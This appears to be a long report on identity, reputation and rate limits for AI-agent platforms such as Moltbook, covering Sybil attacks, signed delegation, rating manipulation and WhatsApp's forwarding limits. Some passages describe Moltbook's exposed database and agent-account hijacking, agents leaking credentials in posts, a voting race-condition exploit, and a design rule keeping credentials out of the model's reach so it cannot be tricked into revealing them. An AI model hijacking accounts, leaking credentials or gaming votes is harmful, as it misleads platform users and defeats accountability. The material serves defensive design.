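| Verified person or firm | An issuer checked evidence of who the owner is | Another person's cooperation, a forged document or a new company |

A private key gives strong evidence that the same party controls an account over time, but it can't show that two accounts belong to different parties. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Ethereum, where a single private key controls an ordinary account. Some newer accounts run as programs with their own rules for approving transactions. Creating one takes 381,489 gas, or about 11 cents at a fee of 0.1 gwei per unit of gas and an assumed price of $3,000 per ether, which is too little to stop someone from opening thousands.

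A platform can seize a deposit, but a deposit doesn't identify anyone. Verifying the owner is the only one of the four methods that lets a platform act beyond the account, for instance by banning the owner's other agents or helping a victim to sue. It also makes duplicate identities harder to get, since an individual has to involve someone else. One person can register several companies, though, so a platform that accepts firms would need to know who owns them.

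### What a claim on Moltbook proved

Moltbook used the second method. It gave each new agent a claim token and a short code, and a human then confirmed ownership by email and with a post on X. This showed that someone with access to an X account had accepted the agent, but not that the person had only one X account or that an AI wrote the agent's posts.

The X post may not even have shown that a person made the claim. *Back to the Future* (2026), a post by the US standards agency NIST, warns that people commonly give agents their own login details. An agent with its owner's X password could post the claim itself and then claim other agents.

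The best-known evidence that the process failed is that Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents but about 17,000 human owners. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* concluded that the site was mostly people "operating fleets of bots".

This probably misreads the ratio. In the later MoltGraph data, no X account except Schlicht's had more than four agents. If that was also true in January, 17,000 owners had at most 68,000 agents, and Schlicht had another 2,328. About 95% of the 1.5 million agents would then have had no confirmed owner. Moltbook's own counter is consistent with this, since it listed only 7% of agents as verified in April.

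The main weakness may have been that Moltbook counted agents before anyone had claimed them. The claiming step may still have limited posting. About 185,000 agents had ever posted or commented by October, close to the 204,000 that Moltbook listed as verified in April. If most of the agents that posted were verified, mass registration inflated the site's membership much more than its content.

### The exposed database

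Even a well-verified owner is accountable only if other people can't act in the owner's name. During Moltbook's first few days, anyone could act in an owner's name. The site's code contained a database key, which would have been harmless if Moltbook had switched on a setting that restricts what each visitor can read. Because the setting was off, strangers had the same access to the database as administrators.

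Wiz found the API key of every registered agent there, and anyone with a key could take over that agent's account. The database also held 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services. The first fix hid the sensitive tables but still let outsiders rewrite posts, as Gal Nagli showed by editing one. Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability a little over three hours after his first message. Jameson O'Reilly, another security researcher, found the flaw independently, and 404 Media reported it.

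As a result, no one can tell from the site's early records which owner was responsible for a post. If Moltbook had fined owners or taken their deposits then, it might have punished the victims of a hijacking.

An API key works like a password. The agent sends it with every request and the server keeps a copy, so anyone who reads the server's database can use it. A signing key is safer because its private part, which signs each post, stays on the agent's machine. The server stores only the public part, which can check signatures but can't make them, so a thief who copied the whole database still couldn't post as anyone. If the signatures were public, readers could also detect a post that an intruder had rewritten.

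A signing key doesn't help if the agent gives it away. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found 572 pieces of text that looked like API keys in Moltbook's early posts and comments. The draft standard *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires that the language model never have access to its agent's credentials. Separate software makes the signatures, so nobody can trick the model into revealing the key.

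### Accounts that appeared to act together

Zhang and colleagues also looked for groups of accounts with the same operator. They searched 27,269 agents over nine days for similar names, duplicate posts and activity at the same times. They found at least one of these signs in 3,734 agents, or 13.7%. One set of 141 accounts had numbered versions of the same name. In the most closely matched pair, the periods of activity overlapped by 95%.

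The largest reported operation posted an identical claim for CLAW tokens 2,411 times under 136 names, or about 18 times per name. The matching text is weaker evidence of a common owner than it seems, because a token claim is a fixed line of code, and two unrelated agents that claim the same amount of the same token will post exactly the same text. Similar timing is also ambiguous, because many agents check the site on the same default schedule. Numbered names are harder to explain without a common owner. But an operator who chose varied names and staggered the posts would have escaped all three tests. Since the tests can both flag unrelated agents and miss coordinated ones, the true share could be higher or lower than 13.7%.

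With reliable owner records, Moltbook could have looked up who owned the 136 accounts instead of inferring it. The X claims might not have been enough, because one operator who controlled all 136 and claimed no more than four through each X account would appear as at least 34 separate owners.

Identity binding also depends on the software that uses it. The highest-scoring post in the data had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents that Zhang and colleagues observed. Mass-registered accounts may have cast many of those votes, but votes could also have come from a flaw in the voting system. Another post explained how to exploit the flaw by sending 50 vote requests at once, and included working code. Verifying every owner wouldn't prevent this, because it takes only one account.

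### A forum where the key is the identity

1F916 does without owners. According to its greeting, which Rheingold quoted, there is no login or account, and "the key is the citizen". The forum treats whoever can sign with an agent's key as that agent. It therefore has no passwords to leak and doesn't need anyone's email address, and no outside company can stop an agent from joining.

The forum's daily quotas have the weakness Douceur identified, because they apply to each key and a program can generate a thousand keys in moments. Unless the forum also restricts new keys, an operator could use them to make a thousand posts and cast 50,000 votes a day. The near-duplicate filter would catch repeated posts, but not reworded ones or votes. Free keys work better where members mainly want to recognise agents they have dealt with before and strangers get little influence.

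Moltbook and 1F916 have nearly opposite protections. An attacker on Moltbook could impersonate a known agent but needed an X account to claim a new one. On 1F916, impersonating an agent requires stealing its private key, but anyone can create a new identity. A platform could combine both protections by letting agents sign their posts and having an owner vouch for each key.

### Why one person, one account doesn't work for agents

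Some sites for humans use proof of personhood, such as an eye scan or a government document, to show that an account belongs to a real person who hasn't registered before. This limits duplicate accounts because people can't copy themselves.

An agent is a program with some text files, so copying one takes seconds. The copy starts with the same memory and will pass any test the original passed. It is also unclear what a platform would count as one agent. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that internet standards engineers meeting in San Francisco in November discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running instance of it. If an agent starts three subagents to do parts of a task, a platform could reasonably count one participant or four.

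Proof that an agent's owner is a unique person is still useful, but it doesn't show how many agents the owner runs or whether the owner has rented the verified account to a spammer. Limiting each person to one agent would block people with good reasons to run several.

A platform can instead let each owner run any number of agents that all share one allowance. In the earlier spam example, each post earned 0.2 cents and cost 0.01 cents to send. Under a quota of 20 posts a day per owner, one verified identity would net 3.8 cents a day. Sending all 5,000 posts in a day would take 250 identities, which would cost $1,250 if people rented theirs out for $5 each. A patient spammer could keep using the same identities, but each would take about four months to pay for itself, during which moderators could find and ban it.

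Votes could work the same way, with each owner getting one vote per post however many agents they have. This wouldn't stop separate owners from colluding, but a single owner could no longer outvote everyone else by copying an agent.

### How signed delegation works

To charge a post to the right owner, the platform needs proof that the owner authorised the agent. Signed delegation supplies this in four steps:

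1. An issuer checks the owner and gives them a credential, which is a signed statement that a program can verify.
2. The owner signs a permission that names the agent's public key, the site, what the agent may do there and when the permission expires.
3. The agent signs each post with its own key and attaches the permission.
4. The platform checks the signatures and deducts the post from the owner's allowance.

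If the agent starts subagents, it can sign a narrower permission for each, and all of them draw on the same allowance. The owner can cut off one agent without affecting the others. Agents don't need the owner's password, so a platform can tell whether the agent or the owner acted.

The platform may not need the owner's name. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. For example, an issuer could give each person a different code for each site. A site would always see the same code for the same person, so it could enforce quotas and bans, but two sites couldn't match their records. The issuer could disclose the name in serious cases, such as under a court order. The IETF draft *Agent Identity Architecture* (April 2026) has a similar aim. It traces every delegation back to a responsible human, but treats this "human identity root"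 as a role, not a universal identifier.

### Standards in late 2026

The drafts agree on much of the technical design. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, would give every agent exactly one identifier, which the agent would prove is its own using short-lived credentials tied to a cryptographic key. They call fixed API keys, the method Moltbook used, an "antipattern". NIST also wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) further proposes tying the credentials to a signature of the agent's current code and model, and checking them at every critical operation, so that an owner couldn't quietly replace a trusted agent with something else.

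None of these documents is a finished standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft as a starting point and may still change it. In February, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), to seek advice on open questions such as how a company should identify its agents. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since published two blog posts on the subject and plans further guidance. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for agents were final, though developers already use many of the drafts.

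Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names eight organisations that work on AI standards, although the two she examined overlapped less than one might expect.

A bigger problem for an agent-only platform is that most of this work is about companies controlling what their own agents can access. Giving each agent exactly one identifier doesn't limit how many agents an operator can create. In Kasselman and colleagues' draft, an identifier is unique only within a "trust domain", and whoever runs the domain can issue as many as they like. Under another draft, Carleton, Steele and colleagues' *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), a service that trusts the platform hosting an agent doesn't reject the agent for being new. This saves businesses from registering each agent by hand, but a discussion site that did the same would rely on every host to limit how many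 agents its customers create.

NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are harder, because a service has little control over their identities and may not be able to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as in its early phases. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also names agent identity standards as a gap. A platform could bind agents to owners today with existing signature methods, but it would have to choose its own issuers and set its own limits per owner.

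### What binding costs

The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition and allows for a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. If several services could link the agent to its owner, they could learn what the owner was trying to do as well as which sites the agent visited. Posts on a discussion site may be less sensitive, but agents often write about the work they do for their owners. A platform also has to protect whatever it collects to verify people, as Moltbook's leak shows. Moltbook displayed owners' X handles publicly, but their email addresses were supposed to stay private.

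Verification also excludes operators who have no document the issuer accepts or can't afford a deposit. A platform could let each operator choose either method, and give a very small allowance to those who can use neither. The allowance would have to be so small that collecting thousands of them wasn't worth the trouble, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale.

NIST notes that in consumer settings the secure method must also be the easy one, or people will keep sharing their passwords. On a site where agents chat without pay, even a five-minute identity check might drive away most honest owners. Such a check is easier to justify on a marketplace, where each account can do more damage and owners expect to earn something.

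Whoever issues identities decides who may take part. Moltbook gave X some of this power, since someone whose X account was suspended couldn't use it to post a claim. A dishonest issuer could also invent a thousand owners, and their credentials would look as valid as anyone else's.

If a platform accepted several issuers, a person refused by one could try another. But a person could also get an identity from each, so with five issuers, a quota of 20 posts a day would become 100. The issuers could stop this by comparing their records, but that would let them link each person's identities, which the separate codes were meant to prevent.

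## Reputation when an identity can be replaced

An account's reputation is a record of its past conduct that changes how others treat it. A seller with a good record gets more orders, and a well-regarded forum member gets more readers. Reputation appeals to platform owners because participants do the judging and the software only has to add up their ratings.

Reputation can restrain anyone only if the record stays with whoever earned it, the ratings reflect real conduct, and other participants read the ratings and act on them. When accounts are easy to open, an agent can abandon a bad record, and its operator can inflate its ratings by opening extra accounts to praise it.

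### Why newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what happens when anyone can change names for free. In its model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Some players leave after each round and new ones replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done before, but not who is behind it.

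Suppose players stay for ten rounds on average. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rules in the last round, and cheat anyone who broke them. Cheating then gains a player 1 extra point. But to regain good standing, the player has to cooperate in the next round while the other player cheats, and so scores 2 points less than in an ordinary round. Cheating therefore leaves a player worse off, and an honest player collects about 10 points.

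If players can change names freely, this arrangement fails. A player can cheat, take a new name, and meet a partner who trusts newcomers. Doing this every round earns about 20 points, so everyone has a reason to do it.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". In the simplest version, a newcomer has to cooperate in its first round while its established partner cheats. An established player who cheats and returns under a new name gains 1 point, but then loses 2 by being a newcomer again. A player who changes names and cheats every round gets nothing, because its partners cheat too.

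The dues reduce the group's total points even if nobody misbehaves. When an established player cheats a newcomer, the two together get 1 point instead of 2. If a tenth of the players are new each round, about 18% of pairs match a newcomer with an established player. Each of those pairs loses half its points, so the group gets about 9% fewer points than it would with full trust. If half the players were new, the loss would be 25%.

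Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better than this once a few players are malicious or make mistakes. The group could trust newcomers as long as nobody misbehaved in the previous round, but a single troublemaker or mistyped key would end that trust. They also describe an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. After an impostor deceived the group for months, members agreed to give a coordinator information to prove that they were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

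In the deterrence condition used earlier, dues are part of R, the cost of a new identity. Liu and Camp's puzzle imposed dues on new email senders by requiring 350 seconds of computing time. An entry fee would let a group trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out people who expected to gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick also suggest "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which work like the permanent, site-specific codes described earlier.

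The model assumes that each player uses one name at a time, which is more realistic for people than for agents. An operator could put a thousand agents through probation at once and keep the spare accounts for later. If the dues consist only of waiting, this is almost free. Dues work better when each account has to sacrifice something, for example by paying a fee or working for low pay for a period.

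### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

An agent with an excellent reputation has the most to lose, which gives it a reason to stay honest, but it also handles the most business, so it can steal more in a single betrayal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models both effects.

In the model, an agent's business depends on its ratings and the length of the record behind them. Each round, the agent either serves its customers and earns a fee, or steals part of the money they have entrusted to it. If it steals, it pays to re-enter the market and starts again with almost no reputation.

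Suppose an agent with a perfect, long record handles $1,000 a round. With the paper's baseline values, it earns a 6% fee if it is honest and can keep 70% of the money if it steals. Re-entry costs $50, and a new identity handles only $10 a round. Suppose also that the agent values each round's income 10% less than the previous round's, and that reputations change so slowly that the amount each identity handles stays about the same. Honest work, at $60 a round, is then worth $600 in total. Stealing is worth about $655, which is the $700 stolen, minus $50 for re-entry, plus about $5 from the new identity's business.

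The table compares this agent with a less established one that handles $200 a round. The deposit is 10% of the money handled, and tying it up costs the agent 3% of the deposit each round.

| Arrangement | $200 agent: value of honesty | $200 agent: value of stealing | $1,000 agent: value of honesty | $1,000 agent: value of stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free re-entry, no deposit | $120 | $203 | $600 | $763 |
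| Re-entry costs $50, no deposit | $120 | $95 | $600 | $655 |
| Re-entry costs $120, no deposit | $120 | $25 | $600 | $585 |
| Re-entry costs $50, 10% deposit | $114 | $75 | $570 | $555 |

When re-entry is free, both agents do better by stealing. When it costs $50, stealing is the better choice only for agents with more than about $446 of business a round, so the smaller agent stays honest and the more reputable one steals. A higher re-entry cost or a deposit makes honesty the better choice for both.

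A better reputation makes stealing more tempting here because each dollar of business is worth 70 cents to an agent that steals it but only 60 cents in future fees to one that stays honest. If the agent were more patient and discounted each round by 5% instead of 10%, the fees would be worth $1.20 per dollar of business, and a better reputation would make the agent more reliable. So reputation works best for agents that expect to stay in business for a long time and can't steal much at once.

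Reputation also reduces the deposit a platform needs. If the $1,000 agent cared only about the current round, the platform would need a deposit of about $608 to keep it honest. Because the agent also values future income, about $79 is enough.

But deposits tie up money that honest agents could use elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger deposit gives honest agents less reason to provide good service, because it makes extra business less profitable. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

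They also find that making a cheating agent start again with a new account generally deters cheating more than letting it keep its old account with a worse rating. An agent that keeps its account also keeps its long record, which still attracts customers. A ban can therefore be a stronger penalty than a bad review, even if the agent can return under a new name.

These results come from theory and computer calculations, not data on real agents. The model also assumes that every betrayal has consequences. In practice, customers may not notice a theft or may mistake it for poor work.

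### Ratings on a public registry for agents

The largest test of agent reputation so far uses ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for registering agents and publishing ratings of them. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorised operators can rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected records from three blockchains between late January and May 13, 2026, and found more than 170,000 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Most registrations were placeholders, and only 3% to 15% of agents on each chain had a valid registration file that listed a service.

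Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil attacks by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first money. They flagged reviewers whose wallets led back to the same source, then removed their ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
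| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of pushing a score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

A shared source of money doesn't prove deception, because an honest testing service that used many wallets would also have one. But the flagged groups often moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automated rating than ratings from independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings.

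The ratings would be hard to use even if they were all sincere. The standard lets reviewers record any number under any label, so a score might be a mark out of 5, a mark out of 100, a yes-or-no answer or revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function takes a plain average, so one extreme number can overwhelm the rest. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

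Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 wouldn't solve this. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect ratings needed to raise the average to a target t is

n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten perfect ratings to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one.

There is also little evidence that reviewers had used the agents they rated. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each chain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment that agents commonly use there. Yet among agents whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median agent had received 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of changing its score.

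The standard's designers warn against using the plain average and expect outside services to choose which reviewers to trust, but Xiong and colleagues argue that adequate services of this kind don't yet exist. An identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer could get a good record without having earned it.

### Repairing the ratings

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry first distinguish working agents from placeholders, and give each label a fixed unit and range. It should then replace the average with a median, or an average that drops extreme values, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

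These changes would help against outliers but not against large numbers of fake reviewers. A median of ratings is reliable only while most of them are honest, and on Base and BNB Smart Chain more than 90% of ratings came from flagged reviewers.

They also want each rating to refer to a real payment or completed task. This would clearly help, but an operator could still pay its own agent from another wallet and get the money back, losing only the transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest making influence more expensive as it grows. Reviewers could put up a deposit they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating, or their ratings could count in proportion to how much they have paid.

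The last repair would limit influence by owner instead of by wallet, using verified identities or the source of each wallet's money to link wallets to owners. The ban on rating one's own agent would then cover every wallet linked to the same owner. Operators could fund their wallets from separate sources, so verified identities would be more reliable. Xiong and colleagues have not tested any of these repairs.

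### A limit on what fake identities can gain

A platform can make fake reviewers' praise worthless to strangers instead of trying to identify the reviewers. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system that does this. Each agent trusts particular other agents up to a limited amount of money. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust connects the buyer to the seller and every link has enough unused trust to cover it. The system can also split a payment among several chains.

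Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a dishonest one. The dishonest agent can create 10,000 fake identities that extend each other $1,000 of trust apiece, but every chain of trust from an honest buyer to any of them still has to pass through one of the two $10 links. Honest buyers can therefore have no more than $20 at risk among all these identities at any one time.

A payment works in three steps:

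1. The buyer's software finds a route through the network. A program on the blockchain checks it, transfers the money and reserves that amount of trust on every link.
2. If the buyer is satisfied, the program releases the reserved trust and adds the amount of the payment to the buyer's direct trust in the seller.
3. If the buyer complains, the reserved trust is gone for good. If the buyer says nothing before a deadline, the program releases it without adding any.

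A new seller can pay a nonrefundable fee to get an equal amount of trust from one of several designated accounts. Friedman and Resnick discussed this kind of entry fee. A seller who pays $5 gets $5 of trust, so stealing that amount immediately would only recover the fee.

Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities. When trust depended on the total number or value of positive ratings, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes, but with AgentValve it didn't change. They estimate that approving a common type of payment would cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $20 job but far too much for a payment of a fraction of a cent.

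Honest agents lose more from missing connections. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments across it. For 44 of them, the network didn't contain enough trust, whatever route the software chose. Even with the loosest route limits tested, only half went through. In denser artificial networks, nearly all did. So distrust of strangers still hurts honest agents, most of all when a market is new.

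The $20 limit also applies only at a given moment. Each satisfied customer extends more trust, so a seller can behave well until the limit is high and then cheat everyone at once, as in Gatta and colleagues' model. If customers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the program restores the trust and the seller can repeat the fraud. AgentValve also relies on the designated accounts being honest, so whoever chooses them has considerable power.

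Fake buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by making false complaints. AgentValve limits this damage by making fake buyers pay honest agents first. If routes have at most six links, fake buyers can destroy no more than $5 of trust for each dollar they pay to honest agents.

A discussion site could use the same principle for votes. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier system, SumUp, that limits fake voters' influence according to how much trust honest members extend to them.

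### Votes and karma on Moltbook

Even accurate ratings have no effect unless other participants use them. Moltbook gave its agents Reddit's voting system, but they rarely downvoted. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 3.16 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes on posts, so downvotes made up about 0.6% of votes, compared with the 10% to 20% they give as usual for Reddit. Of 6.7 million comments, 97.3% had no upvotes, and there were only 1,084 downvotes among them.

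Without downvotes, an agent that misbehaves doesn't build up a bad record. Other agents can complain in posts, but their complaints don't affect its score. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 148,000 Moltbook agents during the site's first month and found 886 posts that discussed the flood of token claims in communities devoted to other subjects. About a third were complaints, including one that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam".

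Karma, the site's reputation score, was almost unrelated to how active an agent was. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points and four posts. Reputation should reward quality rather than volume, so the weak correlation isn't necessarily a fault. But four posts are very little evidence for the highest reputation on the site, and the voting flaw described earlier is another reason to doubt the scores.

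Agents with high karma got more attention. Those with more than 1,000 points got a response to 95.8% of their posts, while about 46% of all posts got no comments or upvotes. Other agents may have favoured authors with high karma, or they may have replied to whatever appeared first, since the site ranks posts by score. Posts that attracted attention for other reasons could also have earned their authors karma.

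Feng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents respond strongly to upvotes. For each of about 45,000 agents, they calculated the share of the agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% for agents with the most karma and about 35% for those near the middle.

The two findings are compatible because one compares each agent's posting before and after its most popular post, while the other compares agents with different amounts of karma. Suppose one agent has 100,000 karma and writes two posts up to its most popular one and three afterwards. Another has 10 karma and writes 400 and then 600. Both wrote 60% of their posts after their most popular one, but the agent with less karma wrote 200 times as many posts. Upvotes could therefore encourage each agent to post more even if karma doesn't predict which agents post most.

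Few agents on Moltbook voted, because voting was never an explicit step in the platform's heartbeat file. But an agent that received an upvote could see it and write more of the same, or its owner could see it and keep the agent running. Votes can therefore influence behaviour even when they contain little information about quality.

But the evidence that upvotes caused the extra posts is weak. If an agent's most popular post is equally likely to be any of its posts, then on average about 43% of its posts will come after it for an agent that writes seven, and 33% for one that writes three. The 35% may therefore reflect chance. The 60% is too high for that, but upvotes may have been easier to get during the busy launch, and agents that stayed on the site would then have written most of their posts after their most popular one. Feng and colleagues had no comparison group of similar agents that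 didn't receive upvotes.

They also found that after their most popular post, 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that were less like their stated personalities. Token claims, which made up most posts at the time, could explain part of both results. These claims had nothing to do with an agent's personality, so an agent that wrote a popular post and then claimed tokens hundreds of times would seem to have become more active and less like itself.

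Moltbook's owner could probably get more votes by adding a voting step to the heartbeat file. But an agent that votes because voting is on its checklist may upvote whatever it sees, which would leave the scores no more informative than before.

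## Rate limits and account caps, tested on Moltbook

A rate limit requires much less from a community than reputation does. The server counts each account's actions and refuses any above a set number, so members don't have to rate each other. Moltbook announced several such limits in its first six weeks, and researchers have since used them to argue that agents obey firm rules and ignore advice, though much of the evidence for that claim has other explanations.

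### How a limit works

On January 31, Moltbook's instruction files set a limit of 100 comments a day, with at least 20 seconds between them. Without the daily limit, an account could have posted 4,320 comments a day. With both rules, it could still post all 100 in about 33 minutes, though not in a single burst as the daily limit alone would have allowed.

Many websites use a smoother method called a token bucket. Suppose an account can store up to ten credits, earns one every 15 minutes and spends one on each comment. An agent that visits every half hour and writes one or two comments never runs out. A script that tries to flood the site gets ten comments through at once and then only four an hour.

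The server also has to update its count before it accepts the next request. If it updates the count slightly late, 50 requests that arrive together can all get through. Moltbook's voting flaw probably worked this way.

Because a limit applies to each account and not to its operator, it turns the price of an account into a price per post. If an account costs R, can post c times a day and lasts d days before moderators ban it, each post costs at least

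R / (c × d)

In the earlier example, each spam post earned 0.2 cents. If an account costs ten cents and is limited to 20 posts a day, each post costs 0.5 cents when moderators ban the account after a day, so the spam loses money. If the ban takes a month, each post costs 0.017 cents and the spam is profitable. If accounts are free, posts cost nothing, however strict the limit is.

Platforms often set stricter limits for new accounts because banned spammers usually come back with new ones. If each new account could post only three times a day, an operator would need 1,667 of them to publish 5,000 posts in a day. However, the operator could open the accounts in advance and wait out the probation period.

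### What limits do to honest heavy users

A rate limit restricts useful agents that post a lot as well as spammers. The agent eudaemon_0 averaged 566 comments a day, so a limit of 100 a day would have blocked more than four fifths of its comments.

The agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* woke every 20 minutes. When they reached Moltbook's limits, their sessions kept running but produced nothing visible. The researchers occasionally had to intervene by hand, and they couldn't tell exactly how many sessions had worked. The operator pays for the language model in these sessions even if the server rejects the result. A platform can avoid some of this waste by telling the agent when it may next post, so its software can skip the visits in between.

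A limit is most useful when a few accounts cause much of the harm. Zerhoudi and colleagues, at the University of Passau, used an automated classifier to label 2.5 million posts and comments on Moltbook. Ten authors wrote 141,258 of the 688,418 that it classed as toxic, manipulative or malicious. If each author could have published only 100 items a day, those ten could have published at most 40,000 in total over the 40 days of data. An enforced limit would therefore have prevented at least 100,000 harmful items, or about 15% of the total, as long as the operators didn't switch to other accounts. (The classifier's labels are rough, so the true figure could be quite different.)

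### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

The best evidence from a human platform comes from WhatsApp, which limits how widely people can forward a message. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them, so the company can't look for harmful ones and remove them. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) cites false rumours about child kidnappers in India that led to more than two dozen deaths.

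WhatsApp originally let users forward a message to 256 chats at once, then reduced the limit to 20 and later to five. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced a trial in July 2018, and the company extended the five-chat limit to everyone the following January. Since April 2020, once a message has been forwarded many times, users can forward it to only one chat at a time. To enforce this, WhatsApp attaches a hidden counter to each message. According to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, the counter goes up with each forward but doesn't record who sent the message. Because the counter travels with the message, opening extra accounts helps users evade this limit less than it would an ordinary quota.

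The limits seem to have reduced forwarding. WhatsApp (2020) reported that total forwards fell by 25% worldwide after its earlier restrictions. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) cites the company's report that highly forwarded messages fell by 70% within about two weeks of the one-chat limit. Both figures include harmless forwards as well as harmful ones. WhatsApp acknowledged that people also forward helpful information, jokes and prayers, and had recently used forwarding to organise public support for health workers.

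Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, modelled how much difference such limits could make. They collected data from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and linked groups that had members in common. In their simulation, a user who decides to share a message sends it to a limited number of groups. Everyone in those groups sees it, and some share it in turn.

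Lowering the limit from 256 groups to five slowed the spread tenfold, and in some cases up to a hundredfold. But a highly contagious message still reached nearly everyone. In a simulation matched to the timing of real posts in India, 60% of users saw the message within 200 minutes, even with a limit of five. In Indonesia, it took more than two weeks to reach 80%.

A delay can still prevent harm if people lose interest before the message reaches them, or if someone uses the extra time to act. About 80% of the images in the data disappeared within two days. Melo and colleagues found a period in which many users had seen a message but few had shared it, and suggested that WhatsApp could turn off forwarding for that message or for suspect users. A limit can therefore give moderators time to stop a message that the limit alone would only delay, although WhatsApp would need a way to identify the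 message without reading it.

Poynter (2019) reported that old, misleading images of nude students at universities increased in circulation by 950% within 24 hours, while WhatsApp's five-chat limit was in force. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 political groups in Brazil and found that users could easily get around the limits. Of the duplicates of content that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times", 59% lacked the mark. If someone saves a video and uploads it again, for instance, the new copy starts without the old one's count. Such copies would be missing from WhatsApp's own figures, so the 70% fall probably overstates the drop in viral content that people saw.

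Liu and colleagues examined 5.2 million messages from nearly 6,000 groups in northern India in 2023 and 2024. They estimated that harmful messages reached about five times as many people as ordinary ones, because fairly small differences at each step compound. Harmful messages branched to about 3.7 new groups at a time and travelled 4.9 steps, compared with 2.85 groups and 4.5 steps for ordinary messages. At those rates, a harmful message reaches about 610 groups in its last step alone (3.7^4.9), more than five times the roughly 110 that an ordinary message reaches (2.85^4.5).

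That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers looked for harmful content only among messages that had already gone viral. Among those, harmful messages reached nearly twice as many people as harmless ones. The study also has no data from before the limits, so it can't show how much further these messages would have spread without them.

A message counter would be weaker among agents. A person has to save and upload a file to avoid the count, but an agent can reword a message in seconds, and the count would start over for the new version. A limit on the account, or better, on its owner, works however the message is worded.

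Slowing a message down might still help on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues found that a ten-hour-old post receives comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, so a harmful post delayed by a few hours could lose most of its audience. But they also argue that misinformation could persist on the site indefinitely, because so much interaction passes through a few highly connected agents.

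### Six changes to Moltbook's instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for the effects of rule changes on Moltbook. They found 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files from January 30 to March 5, 2026, compared each with the one before, and identified six changes. They then compared activity in the seven days before and after each change, though they had only four days of data after the last one.

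| Date | Change in the files | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| February 5 | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Median wait for a first comment rises from 36 to 51 seconds |
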